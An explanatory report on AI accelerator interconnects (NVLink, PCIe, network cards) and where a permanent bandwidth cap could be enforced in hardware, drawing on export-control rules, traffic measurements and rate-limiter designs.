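# Where in AI server hardware a permanent bandwidth cap can be enforced

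## How data enters and leaves an AI accelerator

An AI accelerator is a processor built for AI calculations, such as a data-centre GPU. Developers train the largest AI models on thousands of accelerators, which exchange data throughout the run. Some proposals for governing AI would permanently limit how fast accelerators can exchange data, so that an owner could still run them in small groups but could not usefully join thousands of them to train one large model. This limit, called a bandwidth cap, would have to be enforced in one of the physical parts that data crosses on its way from one accelerator to another.

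A server with eight NVIDIA H100 accelerators is a convenient example. NVIDIA announced the H100 in 2022 and newer machines are faster, but the company has documented this server in detail, and its successors move data through the same kinds of components.

### From one accelerator to its neighbour

Suppose accelerator A holds a block of data in its memory and accelerator B, in the same server, needs it. Circuits on A's die, the piece of silicon they are built on, read the block and pass it to a link controller, the circuit that starts the link and negotiates its width and speed with the receiver. Once the link is running, the controller splits the block into packets, adds codes that let the receiver detect errors, and holds packets back when the receiver has no room for them.

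The packets then reach the SerDes lanes. Inside a die, data moves in parallel on many wires. A SerDes (serialiser/deserialiser) lane turns that parallel data into a single very fast serial signal, and a matching circuit at the far end turns it back. On the H100, each lane carries 100 Gb/s per direction. Two lanes make one NVLink, NVIDIA's own type of link, which carries 200 Gb/s, or 25 GB/s, per direction. Each accelerator has 18 NVLinks, so it can send 450 GB/s while receiving another 450 GB/s. NVIDIA advertises the total for both directions, 900 GB/s.

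The 18 links cross the circuit board to four switch chips, called NVSwitches, rather than running straight to other accelerators. Two of the switches receive five links each, and the other two receive four each. A switch takes in a packet on one port, reads its destination and sends it out on a port that leads to B. There, SerDes lanes and a link controller undo the earlier steps, and the block is written to B's memory. According to NVIDIA, every switch connects to all eight accelerators, and any accelerator can communicate with any other at full speed while the rest do the same. These links and switches form the scale-up network, the very fast connections that join accelerators within a server or rack.

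### From one server to another

If B is in a different server, the block leaves A's die through a second kind of link controller, for PCIe, the standard connection between an accelerator and its host processor, network cards and storage. The H100's PCIe 5.0 connection has 16 lanes at 32 Gb/s each, for a total of 64 GB/s, or about 63 GB/s after encoding overhead.

PCIe leads to a network card, which connects the server to the outside. In NVIDIA's guide to the server, each accelerator has its own card, which runs at 400 Gb/s (50 GB/s). The eight cards sit on two modules, and a board connects the modules to the accelerators and to the two host processors. A card can read an accelerator's memory directly, without the data passing through the host's memory. Short internal cables run from the cards to four connectors at the back of the server, with two cards sharing each connector. From there the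 block travels over a copper or optical cable to a network switch, often through further switches, and into the second server, where it crosses the same parts in reverse order.

This is the scale-out network, which joins servers or racks into a cluster using Ethernet or InfiniBand (a networking standard common in supercomputers). It is by far the slower of the two.

| Connection in the reference server | Per direction | As advertised |
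|---|---|---|
| One NVLink (two SerDes lanes) | 25 GB/s | 50 GB/s |
| All 18 NVLinks of one accelerator | 450 GB/s | 900 GB/s |
| PCIe 5.0 x16 connection of one accelerator | about 63 GB/s | 128 GB/s |
| Network card of one accelerator | 50 GB/s | 400 Gb/s |
| All eight of those cards together | 400 GB/s | – |

An accelerator can thus send nine times as much data to a neighbour as to anything outside the server. The server also has network connections that aren't assigned to a particular accelerator. NVIDIA's guide lists two more dual-port cards, for storage and management, and a few slower management ports. In its earlier white paper on the H100's architecture, NVIDIA put two DPUs in place of those cards. A DPU is a network card with its own processors, which can inspect or limit traffic independently of the host. Accelerators can reach all of these connections through PCIe and the host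 processors, so data could still leave an accelerator by several routes if only NVLink were capped.

### Rack-scale systems

The scale-up network stays inside the box in the reference server, but it spans a whole rack in current systems. NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72 connects 72 accelerators through 18 switch chips in separate trays, so every scale-up link leaves the tray that holds its accelerator. Each accelerator still has 18 links, but each link now carries 50 GB/s per direction, for a total of 900 GB/s per direction. NVIDIA's Rubin generation doubles that again.

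Scale-out bandwidth has grown too. AMD's *AI Networking Built for Scale* (2026) describes Helios, a rack that also joins 72 accelerators, each with up to 2.4 Tb/s (300 GB/s) of scale-out bandwidth. That is six times the bandwidth of the network card in the reference server, and two-thirds of what an H100 gets from all its NVLinks. AMD also lets customers divide the 72 accelerators into isolated groups, but it does so in software that the customer can reconfigure.

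### Firmware and fuses

A link's speed depends partly on settings. When a server starts, the controllers at the two ends of each link test the connection and agree on a width and speed, within limits they read from small memories on the die. Those limits are usually written by firmware, the low-level software stored on the device that configures the hardware, and an update can usually replace the firmware.

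According to NVIDIA, a circuit on the H100 die checks at start-up that the firmware is authentic, and only code that the company has written and reviewed may run. An owner therefore could not make a link faster by writing new firmware, but NVIDIA or someone who found a way past the check could.

A fuse is a one-time-programmable memory bit on the die. The manufacturer sets it with an electrical pulse that permanently alters the material, so software cannot reverse it. Chipmakers use fuses to record a chip's identity and keys, and to disable faulty sections of a die. Firmware cannot override a fuse's setting if a circuit applies it directly, but if firmware reads the fuse and then sets the link speed, a different firmware version could set another speed.

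### Why training needs the traffic

Developers split a training run across accelerators in several ways at once. Tensor parallelism divides single layers of the model among accelerators, which must then swap partial results many times in every training step. That traffic normally stays on the scale-up network. Data parallelism gives each group of accelerators a complete copy of the model and a different share of the training data. After each step, every group has a list of gradients, which are proposed corrections, one for each of the model's parameters. The groups must average their lists before the next step, or their copies of the model will diverge.

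*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) calculates this traffic for Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on H100s in groups of 128. The model has 405 billion parameters, so at 16 bits per gradient, each group sends about 810 GB and receives the same amount every step. A step takes 6.2 seconds, so the traffic averages 131 GB/s in each direction throughout training.

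By contrast, a group of the same size that answers users' questions needs no data from other copies of the model. The data crossing its boundary is text, in the form of tokens (words or pieces of words), and 17 bits are enough to identify any token in Llama's vocabulary. Scher and Thiergart scaled Meta's published speed for a 16-accelerator setup, about 5,000 tokens read per second, to 128 accelerators. The result is 85 KB/s, about 1.5 million times less than the gradients require.

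A cap set between these two figures would severely slow training across groups but barely affect answering users. The estimate is rough. It covers only text, and images or video would need far more bandwidth. It also assumes that the whole model fits inside one group, because a model split across two groups would send intermediate results between them. The training figure is an average for a whole group. Divided among 128 accelerators, it is only about 1 GB/s each, and a network card can carry 50 GB/s, so a cap slightly below today's network speeds would not slow training.

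The main objection to a bandwidth cap is that developers are learning to train with less communication. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) points to DeepMind research that cut the communication needed about a hundredfold, and concludes that the long-term value of such caps is "increasingly questionable". Scher and Thiergart reviewed similar methods and think they are unlikely to close the gap in data volume between gradients and tokens. That gap is more than a millionfold, so a hundredfold saving would still leave it above ten-thousandfold and would mostly change how low the cap has to be. The more serious worry, which Scher and Thiergart also raise, is that developers could put most of their computing into generating synthetic training data. This is the same kind of work as answering users, so a cap would hardly slow it.

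### Where the idea came from

The US Commerce Department described an early version of a bandwidth cap in October 2023, when it tightened its export controls on AI chips. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), its Bureau of Industry and Security asked the public for technical solutions that would keep exported accelerators from being joined in large numbers to train powerful models. Products with such a safeguard could then be exempted from the controls. In the Bureau's example, a set of up to 256 accelerators, with their host processors and network cards, could communicate freely inside the set but at no more than 1 GB/s with anything outside it. Devices in the set might recognise one another by cryptographic signatures, with the keys held in tamperproof silicon.

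Three months later, in January 2024, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation, responded with a working paper, *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, whose subtitle repeats the department's wording. Later authors trace the name "fixed set" to that paper. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes the fixed set as a predefined pod, a small group of accelerators with fast connections to one another and only slow connections to anything outside it.

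Scher and Thiergart adopted the pod idea for a different setting. The export proposals concern chips that a seller builds with the limit and can no longer observe after the sale. Scher and Thiergart instead consider accelerators already in use, under a treaty between states that let inspectors into each other's data centres. Special networking equipment limits the bandwidth of their pods. It has a physical switch between a fast and a slow mode, and cameras and inspectors check the switch's position.

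### Permanent, adjustable and monitored limits

A permanent cap is a limit meant to last for the hardware's life and to survive software and firmware changes. Many published proposals are not permanent in this sense, and their names can be misleading. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, treats "fixed set" as another name for what it calls bandwidth bottlenecking, but its report *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) describes limits that the exporter can update after sale. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* distinguishes the fixed set from an "adjustable cap", under which each accelerator checks the identity of those it communicates with and a regulator can raise or lower the permitted number.

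Nobody knows how people will train models in five years, so CNAS wants limits that can be adjusted as methods change, without locking a whole generation of hardware into one approach. But an adjustable cap needs a channel through which someone can raise it, and attackers will target that channel. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), an earlier CNAS report, proposes a hardened security module on each chip that would stop the chip from operating without valid, up-to-date firmware. It also acknowledges that commercial versions of this technology do not typically withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the chip, and estimates that hardening them would take 18 months to four years.

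A monitored limit depends on continued monitoring. Scher and Thiergart consider its flexibility both a benefit and a weakness. Signatories can relax the limit if large training runs become safe, but a government that changes its mind can also simply swap the equipment back. They write that a limit that must hold for decades would need something more permanent than networking equipment.

A permanent cap also creates problems for the owner during normal use. Accelerators in large clusters fail regularly, and a pod that accepts only its original members cannot take a replacement. Loading a model is even harder. At the very low rate that Scher and Thiergart use as an illustration, copying Llama 3.1 405B into a pod would take about 75 days, so they would allow a fast mode about every 48 hours. A permanent cap would rule that out. The Bureau of Industry and Security's example suggests a possible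 solution, because its limit applies in "at least one of the input or output direction". A cap on outgoing data alone would let a model load at full speed while still slowing the gradients that a pod has to send.

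## Deciding how low the cap must be and which ports it must count

Proposed bandwidth limits range from hundreds of gigabytes per second for each accelerator down to about a kilobyte per second, and the number chosen largely determines which hardware can enforce the limit. One SerDes lane on an H100 carries 12.5 GB/s. A manufacturer can enforce the higher limits by switching off some of a chip's lanes, but even one lane at its normal speed is thousands of times too fast for the lower limits. The rule for what counts toward the limit matters just as much, because it determines which ports the hardware must monitor.

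### The 600 GB/s threshold of 2022

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security began to require licences for exports of advanced AI chips to China. The rule covered chips with both a processing score of at least 4,800 and a total transfer rate of at least 600 GB/s, counting both directions. A chip reaches that score with 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. The 600 GB/s threshold equals 300 GB/s per direction if the chip's links are equally fast both ways, and it matches the total NVLink bandwidth advertised for the A100, the accelerator that NVIDIA sold before the H100.

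This test determined whether a chip needed a licence, and no circuit enforced it. A chip needed one only if it met both conditions, so a manufacturer could keep all of a chip's processing power and avoid the licence by slowing its links, as NVIDIA did with the A800 and H800.

The Bureau counted all of a chip's inputs and outputs except those to volatile memory, which loses its contents when the power goes off. On an H100, each NVLink adds 50 GB/s to the total, and the PCIe connection adds 128 GB/s. The chip can keep nine NVLinks and stay below the threshold, at 578 GB/s, if PCIe counts, or eleven if only NVLink counts.

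The exception for memory was unavoidable, since an accelerator reads its own memory at thousands of gigabytes per second and would fail any test that counted that traffic. A permanent cap would need a more careful exception, because in some systems several processors share memory and can pass data to one another without using a port the cap counts.

The 2022 rule covered chips that "have or are programmable to have" the listed rate. If the rule had left out "or are programmable to have", a manufacturer could have shipped a full-speed chip with a slow firmware setting, and the buyer could have looked for a way to reverse it. As written, a chip falls outside the rule only if nobody can program it to reach the listed rate. That is close to the definition of a permanent cap, and it makes fuses or missing circuits a better way to comply than firmware.

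The Bureau's method of checking was much weaker than its wording. In a technical note, it told exporters to use the highest transfer rate the manufacturer claims in a manual or brochure. A brochure is a reasonable guide to what a product does when it leaves the factory, but it may omit a faster speed that the circuits could still reach. Anyone relying on a permanent cap would have to examine or test the chip itself.

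### What replaced it

The Bureau of Industry and Security dropped the bandwidth condition in October 2023, after learning that some chips outside the 2022 limits offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". Under the new rule, a processing score of 4,800 was enough on its own for a data-centre chip to be controlled. Chips with lower scores could also be controlled if they had a high performance density, which is the processing score divided by the area of the die. The Bureau added density to stop buyers from combining many smaller chips into something equally powerful.

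One company had asked exactly how to add up the transfer rate over all inputs and outputs. In the published document, the Bureau replied that it was keeping the parameter and clarifying the notes, but the revised conditions for advanced chips contain no transfer rate, so the company's question went unanswered.

The same document contained the request for comment with the 1 GB/s example. The Bureau asked for proposals that would be hard to circumvent, with estimates of their cost, time to market and likely demand. If 256 accelerators shared the 1 GB/s equally, each would get about 4 MB/s, roughly 1/77,000 of the per-direction bandwidth at the threshold the Bureau had just removed.

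Two older kinds of interconnect limit stayed in the 2023 text:

- A lower category covers chips with a total transfer rate of 150 GB/s or more, again excluding volatile memory. Bandwidth alone is enough to put a chip in this category, but only anti-terrorism controls apply to it, and these affect a few countries such as Iran and North Korea.
- A separate entry covers equipment that combines the performance of several computers through external connections faster than 2 GB/s per link, in one direction. It leaves out internal connections and "network access controllers", which broadly means network cards.

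The second entry's counting rule is almost the opposite of the 2022 threshold's. It applies to each link separately, so equipment with ten 1.9 GB/s links would pass, and it exempts the network cards that carry most of the traffic between AI servers.

For advanced accelerators, US rules now use thresholds for processing power, die area and memory speed in place of the 600 GB/s threshold. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) eased its licensing policy for some sales to China of chips with a processing score below 21,000 and a "total DRAM bandwidth" below 6,500 GB/s. JD Supra explains that the second figure refers to traffic between the chip and its memory, so it is not an interconnect limit. The latest rule took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it requires licences for data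 centres that sell significant remote computing to Chinese companies, and for chip exports to five more countries.

Chip designers adapt to whatever a regulator counts. In *Chip Architectures Under Advanced Computing Sanctions*, Ning and Wentzlaff (2025) searched for the best designs that comply with US limits on processing performance, device bandwidth and performance density. Their optimised designs were 4% faster at reading a prompt and 27% faster at writing the answer than an existing restricted chip. Writing depends heavily on how quickly a chip can read its memory, and the US limits on chip design did not count that speed, which probably explains the larger gain in writing.

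Ning and Wentzlaff also found that theoretical processing power only loosely predicts a chip's actual performance. When they combined it with limits on other design features, the spread in performance among chips that met the same criteria became up to 42 times narrower. Their work covers running language models, so it doesn't show whether chips with slow links could still join a large training run. It suggests that a permanent cap on one type of port would lead designers to put more bandwidth into the others.

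### An experiment with four accelerators

A cap on training has to be based on the traffic itself, whereas a government can set an export threshold just below whichever product it wants to restrict. In *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (July 2026), Sarbakysh and Moskvin measured the traffic of training and of ordinary use on a small cluster.

The researchers rented two servers, each with two A100s. The accelerators in a server communicated over PCIe at about 32 GB/s, without NVLink, and a single 100 Gb/s (12.5 GB/s) Ethernet connection joined the servers. A monitoring program on each server read the traffic counters every 15 seconds, and the researchers mostly used five-minute averages.

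They trained a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and a smaller mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its network for each token. Both runs spread the model's parameters over all four accelerators, so the accelerators had to collect parameters from one another as well as combine gradients, which adds to the traffic. They also tested inference (running a finished model to answer requests) with text, images and short videos.

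| Workload | Traffic between the two servers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training, both models | 2–3 GB/s on average |
| Low-communication training, 8 billion parameters | bursts of 150–200 MB/s, with almost nothing in between |
| Image generation, one request every two seconds | peaks of about 700 KB/s |
| Video generation, clips of about five seconds | below 1 MB/s, with long gaps between bursts |
| Text, Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters | about 10 KB/s |

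Ordinary training produced at least 200,000 times as much traffic as text generation. Image generation came much closer than text generation to the 1 MB/s limit that Sarbakysh and Moskvin propose. Videos are larger files, but the accelerators took so long to generate each one that they sent less data overall than they did for images.

Loading a model exceeded the limit every time. At 16 bits per parameter, the 70-billion-parameter model is 140 GB and would take 39 hours to load at 1 MB/s. The researchers suggest judging traffic over longer periods, allowing rare bursts, or sending models through a trusted server that checks them first. A permanent cap could include the first two, but a burst allowance large enough to load a model is also large enough to send out a full set of its gradients, because the two are the same size if both use 16 bits per parameter. This is another reason to cap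 only outgoing data.

Low-communication training also produces rare bursts. Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested DiLoCo, a method in which each server trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the servers average their copies. Averaging every 500 steps cut the total data sent between the servers from more than 10 TB to about 100 GB, and training still progressed. Their monitor still detected the run because the bursts were far above 1 MB/s.

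That result is about detecting a run, but a cap has to slow it. The totals give a rough idea of the slowdown. The ordinary run's 10 TB takes about an hour and a half to send at 2 GB/s, and would take almost four months at 1 MB/s. The DiLoCo run's 100 GB would take 28 hours at 1 MB/s. A cap that makes ordinary training impractical would therefore leave this version of DiLoCo perhaps twenty times slower than the uncapped ordinary run, which a patient developer might accept. Sarbakysh and Moskvin expect a reasonable limit to slow training roughly a hundredfold, and they warn that further advances in distributed training may reduce its bandwidth needs below the limit.

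The test was far smaller than the deployments a cap would have to cover. Companies often spread one production model over dozens of accelerators in many servers, and the parts of the model exchange data constantly. A 1 MB/s limit between servers would prevent this exchange, so for large models the boundary has to go around a whole pod. The researchers left out common ways to speed up inference, such as storing and reusing intermediate results, as well as research experiments and non-AI work such as weather simulation. They also did not test reinforcement learning, which consists largely of inference, or methods that train only a small fraction of a model's parameters. Both need less communication than the training the researchers measured.

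The monitor was ordinary software on the user's own machines, and the paper calls it "trivially spoofable", but the traffic figures don't depend on it being secure.

### From four accelerators to a large model

Sarbakysh and Moskvin also estimated the traffic for DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, its gradients total 1.34 TB. If a training step takes 10 seconds, a group of accelerators that holds one copy of the model must send 134 GB/s and receive the same amount. The researchers add the two rates and round the total to 10<sup>11</sup> bytes per second.

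For inference they assume 10,000 tokens per second for each accelerator, a group of 72 accelerators and two bytes per token:

10,000 × 72 × 2 = 1.44 million bytes per second

They round this to 10<sup>6</sup>. With the unrounded figures and one direction only, training needs about 93,000 times as much bandwidth as inference.

Scher and Thiergart's 2024 estimate for Llama 3.1 405B gave a gap of 1.5 million. The training figures are nearly identical, at 131 and 134 GB/s, so the difference comes from inference. Scher and Thiergart assumed about 300 tokens per second for each accelerator, roughly a thirtieth of the DeepSeek-R1 figure. The rate is higher for DeepSeek-R1 partly because the model uses only a fraction of its parameters for each token, and partly because the hardware and software are newer. A permanent cap has to be high enough to leave ordinary users unaffected and low enough to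 block large training runs for the life of the hardware. Faster inference raises the minimum workable cap, while low-communication training lowers the maximum.

### The proposed caps in common units

The table below converts the main proposals to one-way bandwidth per accelerator, assuming that the accelerators inside a boundary share the allowance equally. The last column gives the time needed to send one set of gradients for the 671-billion-parameter model across the boundary. The final row uses the rate implied by Scher and Thiergart's example, in which loading a model takes 75 days.

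| Proposal | Where it applies | Stated limit | Per accelerator | Time to send 1.34 TB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US export threshold, 2022 | One chip, all ports except memory | 600 GB/s, both directions added | 300 GB/s | 4.5 seconds |
| US request for comment, 2023 | Set of up to 256 accelerators | 1 GB/s | about 4 MB/s | 22 minutes |
| Rack uplink cap | Rack of 72 accelerators | 1 Gb/s (125 MB/s) | about 1.7 MB/s | 3 hours |
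| Sarbakysh and Moskvin | Server with 2 accelerators | 1 MB/s | 0.5 MB/s | 16 days |
| Scher and Thiergart's loading example | Pod of 128 accelerators | about 125 KB/s | about 1 KB/s | 124 days |

The 2022 threshold would not have kept chips out of a large training run. It allows each accelerator 300 GB/s. When accelerators train the DeepSeek-sized model in groups of 72, each one needs less than 2 GB/s to exchange gradients with other groups. Slower links can still hurt training inside a server, but they don't stop an owner from adding more servers.

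At 1 GB/s, ordinary training becomes impractical, because each 10-second step would require a 22-minute wait to exchange gradients. With DiLoCo, the pods could exchange data once every 500 steps. They would then compute for 83 minutes and wait for 22, losing about a fifth of their time. Under the 1 Gb/s rack cap they would wait for three hours, and the run would take roughly three times as long as it would with no waiting. These figures assume that a model of this size would still train well with such rare exchanges, and that the pods sit idle during them. Developers would lose less time if they kept computing during the exchange or compressed the gradients.

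The two lowest caps are much more effective against DiLoCo, but they can be too low for inference. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that 72 accelerators answering text requests need 1.44 MB/s, so their limit of 1 MB/s suits a server with two accelerators but would be too low for a rack that counts as a single server. The even lower rate in the last row was enough for the inference speeds that Scher and Thiergart assumed in 2024, but a pod of 128 accelerators at the newer speed would need about twenty times as much.

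Images make the cap harder to set. If two A100s produced the experiment's peaks of 700 KB/s, 72 of them would peak at about 25 MB/s, or 200 Mb/s. That is well under the 1 Gb/s rack cap, though newer accelerators would generate images faster and use more of it.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin handle such cases by negotiation. Their inspector starts from a default of 1 to 10 Mb/s (125 KB/s to 1.25 MB/s), and an owner who shows an unusual need may get a higher limit. With a permanent cap, that negotiation has to happen before the manufacturer builds the hardware.

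### Bursts and averaging windows

At any instant a network connection is either idle or sending at full speed. On the 100 Gb/s connection in the experiment, 10 KB of text crosses in less than a microsecond, at the same 12.5 GB/s as a burst of gradients. The effect of a 1 MB/s limit therefore depends on how long the averaging window is. A one-second window allows 1 MB, while a one-day window allows 86 GB, which an owner could send in a single burst of about seven seconds.

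A long window is convenient for inference because quiet minutes can offset busy ones, but it also helps low-communication training. The gradients of an 8-billion-parameter model come to 16 GB. Under a strict one-second window, sending them takes almost four and a half hours, and the accelerators may have to wait. With a one-day window, the owner can send them in seconds and repeat the exchange five times a day. The total traffic per day is the same under both windows.

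For this reason, Sarbakysh and Moskvin combined two alerts, one for a rate above 1 MB/s and one for more than 2 GB in an hour. The second is stricter for steady traffic, since 2 GB in an hour averages 0.56 MB/s. Image generation that held its peak of 700 KB/s for an hour would send 2.5 GB and set off the volume alert without exceeding 1 MB/s.

Sampling also introduces errors. A training burst can last milliseconds, so a monitor that takes a reading every 15 seconds may miss it or smooth many bursts into what looks like a steady flow. The researchers acknowledge that someone could exploit those gaps until the hourly total revealed the traffic. A hard cap avoids this problem because it acts on the data as it passes.

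The choice of window also affects the hardware. A link that physically cannot run faster than the cap needs no window. A rate limiter on a faster link needs a counter and a clock, and if the window is hours or days long, it must also keep its count through restarts and power cuts. Making the cap permanent would require protecting each of these parts.

### Counting per chip, per server or per pod

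The volume of gradients a pod sends depends on the size of the model, regardless of how many accelerators the pod contains, while its inference traffic grows with each accelerator added. A single cap per pod is therefore the natural way to limit training, but it restricts inference more as pods grow. A cap per accelerator would let the allowance grow with inference traffic, but a large pod could then use its large combined allowance to send gradients.

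The Bureau's example allows 1 GB/s for a set of up to 256 accelerators, which leaves the size of the set open. Each accelerator gets about 4 MB/s in a full set, but 125 MB/s in a set of eight. An owner who wanted more outside bandwidth could therefore ask for smaller sets. A rule could prevent this by fixing the size of the set or by reducing the allowance proportionally for smaller sets.

A cap counted at the chip would also limit traffic within the pod, though the chip seems the simplest place to count because every byte has to leave the die through one of its ports. The same NVLink or PCIe connection may serve a neighbour in the pod or, through other equipment, a distant server. A cap of a few megabytes per second on all of a chip's ports would cut it off from its own pod, and large models could not run. A chip-level cap therefore has to be high enough for traffic inside the pod, or the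 chip needs a way to identify the device at the other end, such as the cryptographic signatures in the Bureau's example.

Counting traffic at the server or pod avoids that problem, because only outside traffic crosses the boundary, but finding all the ports is difficult. Sarbakysh and Moskvin monitored the main network card and PCIe, and note that a complete system would have to include every physical network card and the management networks. How much a missed port matters depends on the cap. A 1 Gb/s management port carries 125 MB/s, which is negligible beside a cap of 300 GB/s but is a rack's entire allowance under the 1 Gb/s proposal and 125 times the 1 MB/s limit.

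## Limiting speed in the accelerator's link controllers

Almost everything an accelerator sends to another device passes through the link controllers on its die. A limit placed there applies before the data reaches a cable, switch or network card, and the owner can't unplug it or swap it for a faster part. The controllers' existing width and speed settings are too coarse to enforce the lower caps, and software can change them. A cap of a few megabytes per second would need a new circuit, though probably a small one.

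### How a link starts

PCIe's start-up sequence is part of a published standard. NVIDIA does not publish the full NVLink specification, but its controllers have to do the same basic jobs. A PCIe link starts in five steps:

1. Each controller checks electrically which of its lanes have a receiver at the other end.
2. The two controllers send each other known bit patterns at 2.5 Gb/s per lane, the slowest speed in the standard, until both can read them reliably.
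3. They number the lanes and agree on a width, normally the largest that both ends support. If a lane is faulty, they can settle on a smaller width.
4. They switch to the highest speed they share and tune the signal to suit the connection. If the link doesn't work at that speed, they fall back to a lower one.
5. Each receiver announces how much free buffer space it has, measured in credits.

Each PCIe data credit then lets the sender transmit 16 bytes of data. The sender subtracts credits for each packet and stops when it has too few for the next one. The receiver returns credits as it clears its buffer, so the sender can never overfill it.

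A designer could slow a link by giving it fewer lanes, a lower signalling speed or fewer credits, or by adding a rate limiter to the controller's data path.

### Fewer lanes or a slower signal

Both ends of a link must use the same width and speed, so a cap in the accelerator limits the whole link, whatever the owner connects to the other end.

However, the available speed settings are far apart. A PCIe link can use 16, 8, 4, 2 or 1 lanes, and each lane on an H100 can run at speeds from 32 Gb/s down to 2.5 Gb/s. The slowest combination carries 250 MB/s after encoding overhead, about 1/250 of the full connection's speed. That is still too fast for the lower caps, because the allowances of separate accelerators add up. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's 2023 example, 256 accelerators share 1 GB/s. If each had the slowest possible PCIe link, together they could send 64 GB/s, enough to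 send the 1.34 TB of gradients from a 671-billion-parameter model in 21 seconds.

A PCIe link has the same width and speed in both directions, so a cap on either can't slow outgoing gradients without also slowing model loading.

Software can already change these settings on current accelerators. The PCIe standard gives each port a target-speed register, which software can use to lower the speed the port offers during start-up. AMD's *PCIe Control* documents a function that selects which PCIe bandwidths an accelerator may use. NVLink has its own controls, which NVIDIA's *NVML API Reference Guide* described as follows in September 2026:

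| Control | Hardware | What it changes | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD's PCIe bandwidth selection | AMD accelerators | Which PCIe bandwidths are allowed | Root user |
| NVLink bandwidth mode | H100 generation or newer | All accelerators in the system | Root user |
| NVLink Reduced Bandwidth Mode | GB200 generation or newer | One accelerator | A user with permission |

A server's owner normally has root access, which is full administrative control of its operating system. The owner is also the person a cap is supposed to restrain, and could use that access to reverse all three settings. A permanent cap would have to remove that ability, for example by irreversibly disabling lanes.

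The manual for NVIDIA's command-line tool lists five system-wide bandwidth modes: full, about three-quarters, about half, minimum and off. It marks the commands for these modes as deprecated from the GB200 generation onwards, where the newer per-accelerator mode is available. Another command keeps a chosen number of NVLinks active and puts the rest to sleep. NVIDIA gives no figure for the minimum mode, but even one NVLink on an H100 carries 25 GB/s, about 6,000 times each accelerator's share in the Bureau's example.

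According to the same manual, an accelerator's PCIe speed and width may drop when it is idle, so an inspector who reads a low speed or width from the management software can't conclude that a cap exists. The inspector would have to load the link with traffic and measure the throughput.

### Fewer credits

Once a sender has used all its credits, it has to wait for some to return before sending more data. Its maximum speed is therefore the amount of data its credits cover divided by the time a credit takes to return. If the credits cover 256 bytes and return after half a microsecond, the link carries at most 512 MB/s.

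Limiting credits works poorly as a cap. The receiver issues the credits, so the accelerator can slow incoming data by issuing very few, but the device at the other end sets how many credits the accelerator gets for sending. To cap outgoing data, the accelerator's controller would have to leave some of the credits it receives unused. The speed also depends on how long credits take to return, which varies with the equipment at the other end.

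The controller cannot enforce low rates without a timer. To slow the same 256 bytes to 4 MB/s, it would have to hold back the credits for 64 microseconds. A clock would then be setting the speed, which makes the circuit a rate limiter.

### The token-bucket rule

A common form of rate limiter is the token bucket. The limiter keeps a count of bytes that the accelerator may send. The count grows at a steady rate *r*, up to a maximum *b*, and falls by one for every byte sent. When it reaches zero, data has to wait. At the start of any period the count is at most *b*, and over a time *t* it can grow by at most *rt*, so:

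data sent in time *t* ≤ *b* + *rt*

Suppose *r* is 1 GB/s, *b* is 1 MB, and a pod has to send 1.34 TB of gradients. The burst allowance is too small to matter, so the transfer takes 1.34 TB ÷ 1 GB/s = 1,340 seconds, or about 22 minutes. If *b* were 1.34 TB, a full bucket would let the pod send everything as fast as its links allow, but refilling the bucket would take about 22 minutes. Either way, the pod can complete only one exchange every 22 minutes in the long run. Like a long averaging window, a large *b* mainly helps developers whose training runs exchange gradients rarely.

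A token bucket is stricter than a daily quota of the same size. With a quota of 86 GB per calendar day, an owner could send 86 GB just before midnight and another 86 GB just after. A bucket that holds 86 GB and refills at 1 MB/s would allow little more than the first 86 GB in that time. A bucket also doesn't need to store its count through a power cut if it starts empty whenever the chip starts. The owner then gains nothing by restarting, although ordinary users have to wait for their allowance to build up again.

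The limiter can act on outgoing data alone, which keeps model loading fairly fast. The cap still slows loading somewhat, because an accelerator that fetches data over PCIe has to send read requests. If each request has a 16-byte header and fetches 512 bytes, the accelerator sends about 4.4 GB of headers to load a 140 GB model. At 4 MB/s that takes 18 minutes, compared with almost ten hours if the cap also covered incoming data. The host could avoid most of the 18-minute wait by pushing the data to the accelerator.

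Very low rates can also make a healthy accelerator look broken. PCIe doesn't allow a controller to discard packets, so the limiter has to delay them, and devices treat a long delay as a fault. At 4 MB/s, a 4 KB reply takes one millisecond. By default, a PCIe device waits no more than 50 milliseconds for a reply, so a queue of about fifty such replies could cause a timeout. The limiter would need to send short control messages ahead of bulk data, while still counting them toward the cap.

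### A rate limiter inside a simulated accelerator

*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma, Forzani et al., July 2026) estimates the overhead of a similar circuit. The paper describes four ways to slow down an AI system that starts to behave dangerously by restricting the accelerator's memory system. One is a rate limiter on traffic from the L2 cache, a store of recently used data that the whole chip shares. That traffic never leaves the die, and none of the four designs limits NVLink, PCIe or any other external link. The researchers tested the circuit in a simulated A100 rather than in silicon.

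In this design, a counter issues one credit each time it reaches a set number of clock cycles, whereas on a link the receiver issues the credits. The cache can send one 256-bit response per credit, and a response that arrives too early waits in a buffer. The limiter stores only one credit at a time, so its burst allowance is one response.

The researchers measured the circuit's size in flip-flops, which store one bit each. Each limiter needs 260: 3 for the counter, 1 for the credit and 256 for the buffer. The A100's cache has 40 banks, each with its own limiter, so the total is 10,400, which the abstract describes as under about 10,000. At roughly 25 transistors per flip-flop, that is 260,000 transistors, compared with 80 billion in an H100. The count leaves out logic that stores nothing, such as the comparator that checks the counter, but the circuit would still be a negligible part of the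 die.

When the researchers cut the cache's response rate to an eighth, the simulated chip's performance fell by 66% for reading prompts but only 19% for writing answers. The new speed settled within about 7,000 clock cycles, or 5 microseconds. These results show that the same bandwidth limit can slow one workload much more than another, but they can't be used to predict how a cap on external links would affect training.

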